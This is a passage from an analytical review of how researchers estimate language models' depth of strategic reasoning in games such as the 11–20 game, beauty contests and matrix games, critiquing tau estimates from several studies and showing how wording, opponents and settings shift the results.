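The models' low scores in the 11–20 game also depend on how Kader and Lee classified the answers. They count every request of 15 or less as random, partly because few people ask for so little. In the beauty contest, they count guesses near zero as unlimited reasoning. A player who follows the chain of reasoning to the end can get the highest possible score in the beauty contest and be classed as random in the 11–20 game.

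This matters most for Claude Sonnet 4. A test on the raw answers shows that its requests were generally lower than those of the Tel Aviv students, so its tau of 0.00 doesn't mean that it kept asking for the safe 20. Kader and Lee classed a large share of the model's requests as random. A request of 15 would be level 5 if counted strictly from 20. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the model followed a long chain of reasoning or none at all.

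Tau also describes a language model poorly when its answers have two peaks. Some of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's requests matched low levels and others matched high ones. When Kader and Lee estimated the share of answers at each level, Gemini did as well as the students or better. But its tau was only 1.00, compared with 3.14 for the students, because a Poisson distribution has a single peak and can't fit both groups of answers. Whether people outperform Gemini in the 11–20 game depends on which statistical model the analyst uses. Kader and Lee acknowledge that the cognitive hierarchy model may not suit such data.

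They found a similar problem in a second version of the game. In this version, a request of 20 earns 20 points and every lower request earns 17, plus the usual bonus of 20 for undercutting the other player by exactly one. Going from 19 to 18 no longer lowers the guaranteed points, so a player has less reason to stop early.

| Player | Tau, standard version | Tau, second version |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.21 | 1.60 |
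| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human samples | 3.14 | 2.45 |

In this version, o1-preview drops from first to third among the models, although its lead in the standard version was small and it is nearly tied with Claude Sonnet 4 here. A higher tau doesn't always mean more steps of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's tau nearly doubled even though most of its answers were now at level 1 and far fewer were at high levels, because the answers had a single clear peak that the Poisson distribution could fit.

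The formula behind tau causes a further problem in this game. Kader and Lee assume that a player calculates the average request they expect from the opponent, rounds it to a whole number and asks for one less. That makes sense in the beauty contest, where the average decides who wins. In the 11–20 game, a player gets the bonus only by asking for exactly one less than the opponent, so the average can be misleading.

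At the students' tau of 3.14, for example, a step-3 player expects 11 percent of opponents to ask for 20, 35 percent to ask for 19 and 54 percent to ask for 18. Asking for 17 would earn about 28 points on average, and asking for 18 about 25. But the expected average request is 18.6, which rounds to 19, so the formula predicts a request of 18. A step-3 player who best responds exactly asks for 17 once tau exceeds about 2.3, whereas the formula predicts 17 only when tau exceeds about 3.6. Nearly a third of the students asked for 17, so their tau may be too high.

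Such estimates would be easier to interpret in games with *level-k distinguishability*, which means that every level up to some limit implies a different action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) is about games with this property.

### Different starting points

The starting point for counting levels also differs across the three games: 50 in the beauty contest, the middle of the opponent's range in the guessing games and 20 in the 11–20 game. A model may count from somewhere else. The largest model in Teo's study guessed 44.4 in the beauty contest at every temperature. That is closest to level 0 if the count starts at 50, but it is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from the top of the range. The guess alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

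Players' explanations of their choices can help identify their level of reasoning. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), coders read the messages that players wrote to their teammates and recorded each player's starting belief separately from the number of steps. The study includes a version of the 11–20 game in which the numbers are arranged in a row and a player gets the bonus by picking the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. In one arrangement, 11 is immediately to the left of 20, so a player who starts from 20 and picks 11 has taken only one step.

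Researchers could read language models' explanations in the same way if the explanations reflect how the models reached their answers. Kader and Lee estimated levels only from the final numbers.

### Models from 2026

Kader and Lee expect the gap between standard and reasoning models to narrow, because developers may train newer standard models on the output of reasoning models. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison across all three games using models from 2026. Two studies of newer models come close to doing so, but neither shows whether a model keeps its level or its rank from one game to another.

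In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models play beauty contests against recorded human choices. The 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google won between 8 and 17 percent of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 percent, while GPT-4.1, an older standard model, won 17 percent. These win rates don't measure how deeply the models reasoned, because a model that guesses 50 and a model that reasons all the way to 0 will both usually lose to people who guess around 25.

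In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model received a strategic depth score that combined its results in two beauty contests, the 11–20 game, and two centipede games, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take the larger share. The scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, which Affonso interprets as a sign that models are becoming alike in strategic depth.

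In that last game, unlike in Arad and Rubinstein's, the player with the lower request receives it and the other gets nothing, so there is no bonus for undercutting by exactly one. Nine of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played each game only once against each fixed opponent, which leaves little data for separating noise from a change of level. Because the score combines several games, two models could get the same score even if one did better in the beauty contest and the other did better in the centipede game.

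## Language models in matrix games with different incentives and stakes

In all three of Kader and Lee's games, players pick a number and do well by outguessing the others. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, used a wider range of incentives, including games that reward trust and games that tempt players to betray each other. They tested 22 language models in 13 matrix games, which are games whose payoffs fit in a table, and estimated a separate tau for each model in each game:

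- three competitive games with baseline, high and low stakes, in which the players' interests are mostly opposed
- three stag hunts, in which both players earn the most if both take a risk, but each also has a safer option
- three prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player can cooperate or defect
- a sequential game, in which the second player sees the first player's move
- two Bayesian coordination games, in which players know only how likely each of two payoff tables is
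- a signaling game, in which one player sees the true payoffs and the other sees false ones

Each model answered each prompt 30 times. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include reasoning models such as o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, as well as six smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The prompts asked for only the choice. Reasoning models could still think before answering, but standard models had to answer at once.

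### The truncated quantal response model

Jia and colleagues estimated tau with a truncated quantal response model, which adds mistakes to a cognitive hierarchy. In their baseline prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

The share of players at each level, f(k), and their beliefs about lower levels are the same as in a cognitive hierarchy, except that players also expect lower levels to make mistakes. Level-0 players choose at random. A level-k player's beliefs give an expected payoff U_k(a) for each action a. The player then chooses a with probability

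P_k(a) = exp(γ × k × U_k(a)) / [sum of exp(γ × k × U_k(b)) over all actions b]

The second parameter, gamma (γ), determines how strongly payoffs influence choices. If gamma is zero, players at every level choose at random. If it is very large, players above level 0 almost always pick the action with the highest expected payoff. Since the formula multiplies gamma by k, players at higher levels also make fewer mistakes.

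Suppose that gamma is 0.5 and tau is 1. A level-0 player defects half the time. A level-1 player expects a random opponent, against whom defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 1.5, and so defects 68 percent of the time. A level-2 player expects an equal mixture of levels 0 and 1 and defects 80 percent of the time. The overall probability of an action is the average across levels:

P(a) = f(0) × P_0(a) + f(1) × P_1(a) + f(2) × P_2(a) + …

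Finally, Jia and colleagues estimate tau and gamma from the model's 30 answers by maximum likelihood. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, they estimated both parameters separately for each game. They intended gamma to absorb differences in context, so that tau would measure only depth of reasoning.

### Tau in different games

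The table shows tau for ten of the models in eight of the games.

| Model | Competitive, baseline | Competitive, high stakes | Competitive, low stakes | Stag hunt, baseline | Stag hunt, high payoff | Prisoner's dilemma, baseline | Sequential | Bayesian, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.741 | 4.311 | 3.126 | 2.800 | 0.628 | 0.143 | 2.846 | 4.225 |
| o3-mini | 1.309 | 2.087 | 2.430 | 3.550 | 4.226 | 3.352 | 0.635 | 4.225 |
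| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.075 | 1.198 | 0.233 | 3.550 | 4.226 | 2.718 | 0.516 | 4.225 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.599 | 1.435 | 3.892 | 2.398 | 3.434 | 2.564 | 0.144 | 1.197 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.202 | 1.202 | 1.958 | 2.487 | 1.609 | 2.461 | 1.683 | 4.225 |
| GPT-4o | 1.543 | 1.936 | 0.729 | 0.602 | 0.143 | 1.665 | 0.222 | 1.953 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.131 | 0.982 | 0.036 | 3.390 | 1.322 | 1.333 | 0.717 | 4.225 |
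| Granite 3.1 MoE | 1.098 | 1.257 | 1.336 | 3.396 | 2.405 | 3.895 | 1.560 | 2.407 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 1.428 | 0.003 | 3.429 | 1.127 | 0.128 | 1.360 | 1.480 | 1.261 |
| GLM-4 | 1.177 | 0.962 | 1.488 | 1.250 | 0.436 | 1.392 | 0.748 | 0.639 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest tau of all 22 models in the baseline competitive game, at 0.075, and shares the highest in the high-payoff stag hunt, at 4.226. Across all 13 games, o1-preview's tau ranges from 0.069 in the prisoner's dilemma with high punishment to 4.741 in the baseline competitive game. It had the highest tau in all three of Kader and Lee's games, but here it has the lowest tau in the baseline prisoner's dilemma.

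The rank correlations below measure how well a model's rank in one game predicts its rank in another. Jia and colleagues don't report these correlations, which were calculated for this report from their published estimates for all 22 models. A value of 1 means the models have the same order in both games, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Games compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Competitive and stag hunt, both baseline | 0.32 |
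| Competitive and prisoner's dilemma, both baseline | −0.07 |
| Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma, both baseline | 0.34 |
| Competitive, baseline and high stakes | 0.40 |
| Competitive, baseline and low stakes | 0.61 |
| Competitive, high and low stakes | 0.49 |

None of the three correlations between different kinds of game is significant at the 5 percent level, which with 22 models requires a correlation of about 0.42. Leaving out o1-preview, which ranks first in the baseline competitive game and last in the baseline prisoner's dilemma, changes the correlation between those two games only from −0.07 to 0.07. Rankings are more consistent between versions of the competitive game, but changing the stakes still reorders many of the models.

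### Higher stakes

The competitive games have three versions, in which the largest payoff is 3 (low stakes), 10 (baseline) or 20 (high stakes). The best response to each action is the same in all three, so the games are a reasonable test of Alaoui and Penta's prediction that higher stakes never reduce the depth of reasoning.

Estimated tau rose from the low-stakes to the high-stakes version for 11 of the 22 models and fell for the other 11. Only six models showed an increase at both steps, from low stakes to baseline and from baseline to high stakes. GPT-4o's tau, for example, rose from 0.729 to 1.543 to 1.936, while Granite 3.1 8B's fell from 3.429 to 1.428 to 0.003.

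These results give no evidence that language models reason more deeply when more points are at stake. But the language models couldn't spend the points, so they may have had no more reason to think hard for 20 points than for 3. The estimates are also noisy. In all three versions, the model used to estimate tau fitted Granite 3.1 8B's choices hardly better than random guessing would, so the fall in Granite's tau is probably weak evidence about its reasoning.

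The stag hunts can't test the prediction because raising the payoff also changes the best response to a random opponent. In the baseline, the risky option earns 8 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise, while the safe option earns 7 or 5. Against a random opponent, the risky option earns 4 on average and the safe one 6, so a level-1 player chooses the safe option. In the high-payoff version, the risky option earns 20 if both players choose it, which raises its average to 10, so a level-1 player chooses the risky option.

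A player who always chose the safe option would therefore seem to reason deeply in the baseline and not at all in the high-payoff version. This may help explain why tau fell for 18 of the 21 models with estimates for both. In one stag hunt, o1-preview justified the safe option by noting that it guaranteed a payoff of at least 5.

### Step-by-step prompts

Jia and colleagues also gave 13 of the models a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked them to explain their reasoning step by step before choosing. Tau rose in 81 of the 166 comparisons with the original prompt and fell in 85. For the same model, the effect could differ greatly between games. Claude 3 Opus's tau rose from 1.131 to 4.264 in the baseline competitive game but fell from 3.390 to 0.270 in the baseline stag hunt.

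Claude's written reasoning in the competitive game suggests that the higher tau doesn't reflect a longer chain of beliefs. Claude looked for the row with the best worst-case payoff, a rule known as maximin, and broke a tie by choosing the row with the larger maximum. Neither step requires predicting the opponent's choice. The model used to estimate tau has no category for maximin, so it fits such choices with some mixture of levels.

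Jia and colleagues found the same rule in almost all of o1-preview's reasoning, while o3-mini usually tried to predict the opponent's choice and DeepSeek-R1 assumed that opponents would pursue their own payoff. The three models' estimates may therefore differ because the models use different rules, as in the toolbox account of human play, rather than different numbers of steps.

Longer reasoning didn't go with a higher tau either. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 10,980 tokens in the baseline competitive game, where its tau was 0.075. In the baseline stag hunt, it wrote 1,765 tokens and had a tau of 3.550. Jia and colleagues describe its reasoning in the competitive game as repeated self-doubt. The best responses in that game form a cycle, so a model can think about it for a long time without settling on an answer.

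### Assigned personas

In another experiment, Jia and colleagues began the prompt with a description of a person, including traits such as age, sex, education, religion and political views, and asked the model to consider how such a person would make decisions. They then used regressions to estimate each trait's effect on tau.

The paper emphasises that some models reasoned more deeply with a female persona. The increase was 0.27 for GPT-4o, 0.19 for Granite 3.1 MoE and 0.15 for Claude 3 Opus. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.0 reasoned less deeply with homosexual and bisexual personas, but neither effect is significant at the 5 percent level.

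The evidence for these effects is weak because the researchers tested so many of them. Across 22 models and 22 traits, they estimated 484 effects and marked 30 as significant at the 5 percent level. About 24 would be significant by chance if no trait had any effect. They also conclude that chain-of-thought prompts make models more sensitive to the persona, but for the same models, their tables show 13 effects significant at the 5 percent level with those prompts and 19 without them.

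Even if some of the effects are real, they are small compared with the differences between games. No significant effect under the original prompt is larger than about 0.5, while DeepSeek-R1's tau varies by more than 4 from game to game. Also, a model given a persona has to predict what someone else would do, so a change in tau may reflect the model's stereotypes about that person instead of its own depth of reasoning.

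### Whether tau measures depth in these games

In the baseline prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so a level-1 player and a level-5 player both defect. Their choices can't show which of them reasoned further. The same problem affects most of the 13 games.

| Games | Predicted choices |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, baseline and low punishment; both Bayesian games; signaling game | one action is dominant, so all levels above 0 choose it |
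| Stag hunt, baseline and high payoff; sequential game | no action is dominant, but all levels above 0 still choose alike |
| Stag hunt with unequal payoffs; prisoner's dilemma with high punishment | level 1 is indifferent in one role, and all levels from 2 up choose alike |
| The three competitive games | levels 1 to 4 differ if the player takes both roles |

In the first eight of these games, tau can only measure how reliably a model picks the predicted action. A model may pick another action because it reasons less or because it gives weight to the other player's payoff. If a model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma to help both players, its tau falls towards zero. Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 does well in the prisoner's dilemma because its training favours mutual benefit. But its tau of 2.718 in the baseline version would mean it usually defected.

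Even as a measure of reliability, tau is ambiguous. A game with two actions, identical for both players, yields only one useful number, the share of choices that match the prediction. The model then has to determine two parameters from it. Suppose that a language model defects 27 times out of 30. If gamma is very large, every level above 0 defects, and only level-0 players sometimes cooperate. In that case,

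share who defect = 1 − ½ × e^(−τ)

and a share of 0.9 gives a tau of 1.6. If gamma is 0.5, the same 27 defections require a tau above 4. Both pairs of values fit the choices equally well.

Some of the published estimates closely match this formula. In the high-payoff stag hunt, where all levels above 0 take the risk, the table includes estimates of 0.143, 0.628, 0.916, 1.322 and 1.609. The formula gives these values, to within 0.001, for 17, 22, 24, 26 and 27 risky choices out of 30. But the gammas listed for these results are much too small for the formula to apply, so it isn't clear how to reconcile them with the estimates.

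The highest estimates of tau, 4.225 and 4.226, appear 14 times in total, always in games where all levels above 0 choose the same action. If a model picks that action all 30 times, a higher tau always fits its choices better, so the estimate has no upper limit. The repeated values may therefore be where the software stopped searching.

When gamma is zero, all levels choose at random, so tau doesn't affect the fit. Jia and colleagues list a gamma of 0.000 for 79 of the 208 results with a published gamma. In one of the Bayesian games, o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus each have a gamma of 0.000 and a tau of 4.225, and the fit is exactly as good as random guessing. GLM-4's gamma is 0.000 in 12 of the 13 games, although its tau in those games ranges from 0.173 to 1.488.

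Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For o1-preview, Jia and colleagues list a tau of 0.069 with a log-likelihood of −0.023. A tau of 0.069 means that 93 percent of choices come from level 0, so the fitted model can't give either action a probability above 53 percent. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit for which 0 is perfect, could then be no better than about −1.26, while −0.023 would require almost perfect predictions. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, so the low end of o1-preview's range is doubtful.

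Mistakes like this can easily go unnoticed. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier release of the same benchmark after a check against the models' raw answers found that the software had recorded default values as choices and that one game had the wrong equilibrium as its target.

### Games that can separate levels

The competitive games provide better evidence about depth. The table shows the baseline version, with the row player's payoff first.

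| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10, −10 | 0, 5 | −5, 8 |
| Row 2 | −10, 10 | 5, 0 | 8, −5 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | −5, 5 |

Against a random opponent, row 1 and column 3 earn the most on average, so level-1 players choose them. A level-2 row player expects column 3 and picks row 2, while a level-2 column player expects row 1 and picks column 3. Level-3 players choose row 2 and column 1, and level-4 players choose row 1 and column 1. Level-5 players choose row 1 and column 3, the same as level-1 players. The game can therefore separate levels 1 to 4 under the level-k model, but only if the analyst sees a model's choices in both roles.

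Even here, tau often describes the choices poorly. Jia and colleagues published fit statistics for 16 of the models. In the baseline competitive game, nine of them have a log-likelihood within 0.05 of the −2.197 that random guessing would achieve. The nine include QwQ-32B, which has the second-highest tau (3.599), and DeepSeek-R1, which has the lowest, so neither model's tau is good evidence of how deeply it reasoned.

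Jia and colleagues also used a game from Stahl and Wilson's research, in which six language models scored higher than the human participants. Level 1, level 2 and the equilibrium type each choose a different row in this game, so it gives a more informative comparison of depth than most of the others. It can't distinguish level 3 from level 1, though, because both choose the same row.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma can also reveal a player's level of reasoning. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, asked people for their strategy in this game and their beliefs about other people's strategies. No single strategy is best against all others, so a player's beliefs matter. From both answers, they classified a substantial share of people as level 1 or level 2. People with higher cognitive ability or more experience tended to be at higher levels.

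### Consistent levels against different opponents

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *CHBench* that language models reason at consistent levels, which seems to conflict with the large changes in Jia and colleagues' results. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-max. The models played each other in 15 matrix games, each lasting 30 rounds. Four were classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 11 had randomly generated payoffs.

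Liu and colleagues fitted both a level-k model and a cognitive hierarchy model, then measured how much each language model's average level varied between opponents. The variance was always below 0.1, which they take as evidence of consistency.

This result is about changing the opponent, so it doesn't show whether a model's level is stable when the game changes. Suppose that, against every opponent, a model plays at level 0 in half of the games and at level 2 in the other half. Its average level is always 1, so the variance between opponents is zero, even though its level differs by two steps between the two halves.

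The paper's formula fits the choices from one game at a time, but Liu and colleagues report only one average level for each language model under each type of prompt. They don't make clear whether they pooled the games or averaged separate estimates. Either way, the averages can't show whether a model's level changes between games.

In the baseline condition, the models also couldn't adapt to their opponents, because the prompt gave the payoffs and the round number but not the opponent's identity or past moves. Any differences between opponents must therefore come from randomness in the models' answers or from the estimation. These differences aren't always negligible. In the cognitive hierarchy fit, Qwen-max's variance of 0.071 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.27, about a third of the gap between the highest and lowest of the six models.

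Ten of the 15 games have only two actions, so levels 1, 2 and 3 can't each choose a different one. Many standard games also give different levels the same action, according to *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. Liu and colleagues found that levels 3 and 4 made almost identical predictions in their games. As a result, the estimates depend heavily on the highest level the analyst allows. In the cognitive hierarchy fit, GPT-4o's average level is 0.64 if the highest level is 2, 1.25 if it is 3 and 1.90 if it is 4.

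Rankings were more robust in that fit. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed places, and they were almost tied. In the level-k fit, Llama 3.1 70B moved from third to first when the highest level rose from 2 to 3, even though its choices were the same.

### The effects of memory and advice

Liu and colleagues also let the models see the choices and payoffs from all earlier rounds. This gave the models a chance to respond to their opponents, so it is a better test of consistency than the baseline. In the level-k fit, the variance between opponents rose for five of the six models but stayed below 0.1. All the opponents were language models with fairly similar estimated levels, so the models may have had little reason to treat them differently.

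The average level rose for all six models when they could see earlier rounds. In the cognitive hierarchy fit, Qwen-max rose from 0.44 to 1.23, while GPT-4o rose only from 1.25 to 1.32. Liu and colleagues interpret these increases as better strategic reasoning, but a model that has seen its opponent make the same choice ten times can respond to that pattern in a single step. As in Nagel's repeated beauty contests, a player can seem to reason more deeply after only learning what others do.

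In another condition, each model discussed the game with a second copy of itself, acting as an adviser, before choosing. The average level fell for five of the six models and rose only for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's average fell from 1.25 to 0.69 in the cognitive hierarchy fit. When models had both advice and memory, most estimates were between those for advice alone and memory alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these conversations impair strategic reasoning, perhaps because the models follow cooperative suggestions that aren't in their own interest. But the models' average payoff across all pairings in the published results rose from 2.15 to 2.41 points per round after they talked to an adviser. Advice that led both players to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma would raise their payoffs and lower their estimated levels, even if they reasoned as carefully as before.

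## Changing the wording, opponent or settings within one game

When a language model's estimated level changes from one game to another, the cause could be a difference in the games' payoffs, anchors or predicted choices. The cause is easier to find when researchers keep the rules the same, or nearly the same, and change only one thing, such as the language of the prompt, the description of the opponent or the size of the model.

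### Language and role

In early 2024, Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave the 11–20 game to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in 1,000 separate sessions each (*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, 2024). Apart from GPT-3.5, the models mostly chose 19 or 20, which are levels 1 and 0. The students in Tel Aviv most often chose 17, which is level 3.

The researchers then translated the rules into three other languages. In a separate test, they told the models to play as a rational player or a human player. The table shows two models' average requests.

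| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English, no role | 19.00 | 15.51 |
| Chinese | 19.99 | 17.51 |
| Spanish | 19.15 | 15.11 |
| German | 19.01 | 18.09 |
| Rational player | 19.00 | 15.26 |
| Human player | 19.00 | 15.27 |

GPT-4 always asked for 19 when the rules were in English and almost always asked for 20 when they were in Chinese, so translating the rules moved it from level 1 to level 0. More sessions in English would have made the level 1 estimate look more certain without revealing that it depended on the language.

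GPT-3.5 asked for less than GPT-4 in every language, so the two models kept their order. An analyst who counts down from 20 would record a request of 12 as level 8, but GPT-3.5's explanations show that it wasn't reasoning more deeply than GPT-4. It justified a request of 12 by saying that the other player might ask for 13, which would earn it 32 shekels, and called this the most it could receive. The maximum is actually 39, which a player receives by asking for 19 when the other player asks for 20.

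The assigned roles made no difference to GPT-4 and little difference to GPT-3.5's average, but they made GPT-3.5's requests more alike. The standard deviation fell from 2.6 to 0.7 for the rational player and 1.0 for the human player. So telling a model to act like a human, as Kader and Lee also did, doesn't guarantee that its answers will vary as people's do.

Sample answers had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's average request was 17.8 after three sample answers of 18, 19 and 20, and 14.0 after sample answers of 11, 12 and 13. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models mostly copied the examples. GPT-4 doesn't fit this explanation well, because its average request was 12.5 after the high examples and 14.4 after the low ones.

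### The same prompt at a later date

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024. GPT-4's requests in the standard game were the same as before, but Claude 3 Sonnet's average fell from 19.99 to 19.03. Claude had moved from level 0 to level 1 with the same prompt, although the researchers list only one dated version of the model. They warn that companies may update models without announcing it.

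The effect of a prompt could even reverse between dates, so a result from one date would have been wrong for the other. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's average request from 19.99 to 19.78 in April but raised it from 19.03 to 19.88 in October.

### Small changes to the rules

Arad and Rubinstein also created two variants of the 11–20 game. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the costless version, which Kader and Lee also used, every request below 20 guarantees the same amount. Compared with the original game, people chose 19 more often in the cycle version and made nearly the same requests in the costless one.

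GPT-4 asked for 19 in every session of all three versions. This fits a stable level 1, since a player who always expects the opponent to ask for 20 would also ask for 19. But GPT-4 could also have been giving a fixed answer that doesn't depend on the payoffs. It sometimes explained that a request well below 19 would give up guaranteed money, yet it also asked for 19 in the costless version, where a lower request would not.

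GPT-3.5's average request rose from 15.5 in the standard game to exactly 19 in the costless version. Lower requests cost less in that version, so a player who had reasoned four or five steps in the standard game would have had less reason to stop after one. This is further evidence that GPT-3.5's low requests in the standard game didn't come from deep reasoning.

### Opponents described as humans or AI models

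Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, kept the rules of the beauty contest with p = 2/3 and changed only whether the opponents were described as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each of 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 50 times with each description. The table shows the median guesses of eight of these models.

| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
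|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |

For 23 of the 28 models, the median guess was significantly lower against other AI models than against humans. If steps of reasoning are counted from a starting guess of 50, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 2.3 steps against humans to 4.2 against AI models, and GPT-5 went from about 2 steps to the equilibrium.

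These changes rule out a constant level but not absolute persistence, which allows a level to depend on the opponent. People also tend to choose lower numbers against opponents who seem more able. A guess of 22 against humans is sensible because it is close to the winning guesses in Nagel's sessions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median guess stayed at 50, but only because the model didn't respond to any opponent.

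Whether 0 is a good guess against AI models depends on which ones are playing. If all 28 models played in one contest, each entering its average guess against other AI models, the guesses would average 8.6 and the target would be 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median guess of 9 would beat GPT-5's guess of 0. In a contest among only the 12 models that switched to a median of 0, the target would be about 1, and a guess of 0 would beat 9. The models were right to lower their guesses, but many lowered them too far for a mixed group.

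The label "AI models like you" conflicts with level-k reasoning, because a level-k player assumes that everyone else is one step behind. If all players reason the same way, the only guess that is a best response to the others is 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average guess against similar models was 6.0, but if those models also averaged 6.0, the target would be 4.0.

### Belief or self-awareness

Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness and classes 21 of the models as self-aware. But a model can be classed as self-aware if it guesses lower against AI models than against humans and doesn't guess higher again when the opponents are "like you". A general assumption that AI models are good at mathematics would be enough to produce this pattern.

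The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is more relevant to self-awareness. Among the 21 models, the median guess fell by an average of 1.15 points from the first label to the second, compared with 15.6 points from humans to other AI models. The average guess fell for 20 of the 21, so the effect is consistent, but "like you" may simply suggest a more capable opponent.

The exact wording of the prompts is also uncertain. Those printed in the paper refer to "other AI models", but the results section refers to "advanced AI models". The word "advanced" would itself be a reason to guess lower. Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording and that other versions need testing.

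The labels also changed how the models ranked. Across all 28 models, the rank correlation between average guesses against humans and against other AI models is only 0.21, calculated from the published averages. One reason is that 18 of the models averaged between 18 and 22 against humans, so there is little difference to rank them by. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, for example, were less than one point apart against humans but 12 points apart against AI models. The guesses against humans may mostly reflect similar beliefs about people, which would hide differences in the models' reasoning ability.

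Researchers can test more directly whether a model responds correctly to its opponent when they know the opponent's strategy. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) did this with computer-generated betting games that resemble small versions of poker. The opponents were programs with fixed strategies. The prompt described the opponent's strategy in full in some matches and omitted it in others.

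In five of the games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program, so they scored the models from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the description and about 1 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.71 to about 1, while the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 both times. Responding to a full description is easier than responding to a label, because a model that knows the strategy can calculate a response without guessing what the opponent will do.

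### Size, temperature and training

Teo tested Qwen 2.5 in 360 combinations of five settings: model size, temperature, compression, type of training and the description of the game. The models were either base models, which only learn to continue text, or instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. The descriptions were neutral, cooperative or competitive.

The main statistical results come from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot gives each player 0.4 tokens, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 net but raises the group's total by 0.6.

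Instruction tuning had the largest effect on the first contribution, which was higher in tuned models than in base models. Size had no detectable effect on the first contribution, but larger models gave less in the second half of the game. A higher temperature mainly made first contributions more varied, and compression had no overall effect.

The cooperative and competitive descriptions made no difference on average, but the competitive one tended to raise the first contributions of smaller models and lower those of larger ones. Averaging across sizes can therefore hide an effect of wording.

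Teo also tested wording in a version where players could pay to take tokens away from others. He called this penalty "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points" without changing its cost or effect. In the last round, the model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) contributed 10.7 tokens with the word "punishment" and 5.9 with "points". No word consistently produced the highest or lowest contributions across the four model sizes tested.

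In the beauty contest, Teo reports that larger models guess lower and so reason more deeply. At three of the five temperatures, the guess falls with each increase in size for four of the six models. The exceptions are the 3-billion model, whose guess depended on compression, and the 32-billion model, which always guessed 44.4. The reported p-value of 0.042 leaves out both exceptions, and it is the lowest possible for four models, which can be ranked in only 24 ways. The evidence that size determines depth is weak because it excludes the largest model.

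Newer models often have a setting for how long they think before answering. In their betting games, Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high settings for four models on identical deals. All four won more with the high setting, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant.

### Whether the category of game determines the level

Teo concludes that language models are "static, category-retrieved level-k players". On this account, training links each category of game to a level of reasoning, and the model recalls that level and uses it for the whole game instead of working one out from the rules.

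The evidence that the level is static comes from how contributions changed over time. In the human experiment used for comparison, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, and none of the 360 combinations matched the human decline.

To test whether the models recall a level for each type of game, Teo changed what the prompt told them about when the game would end. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another than when the game had a fixed end. But at four of the five temperatures, it didn't contribute less when the prompt announced the final round. Teo takes this as a sign that the model recognises the type of game but doesn't reason backwards from its end.

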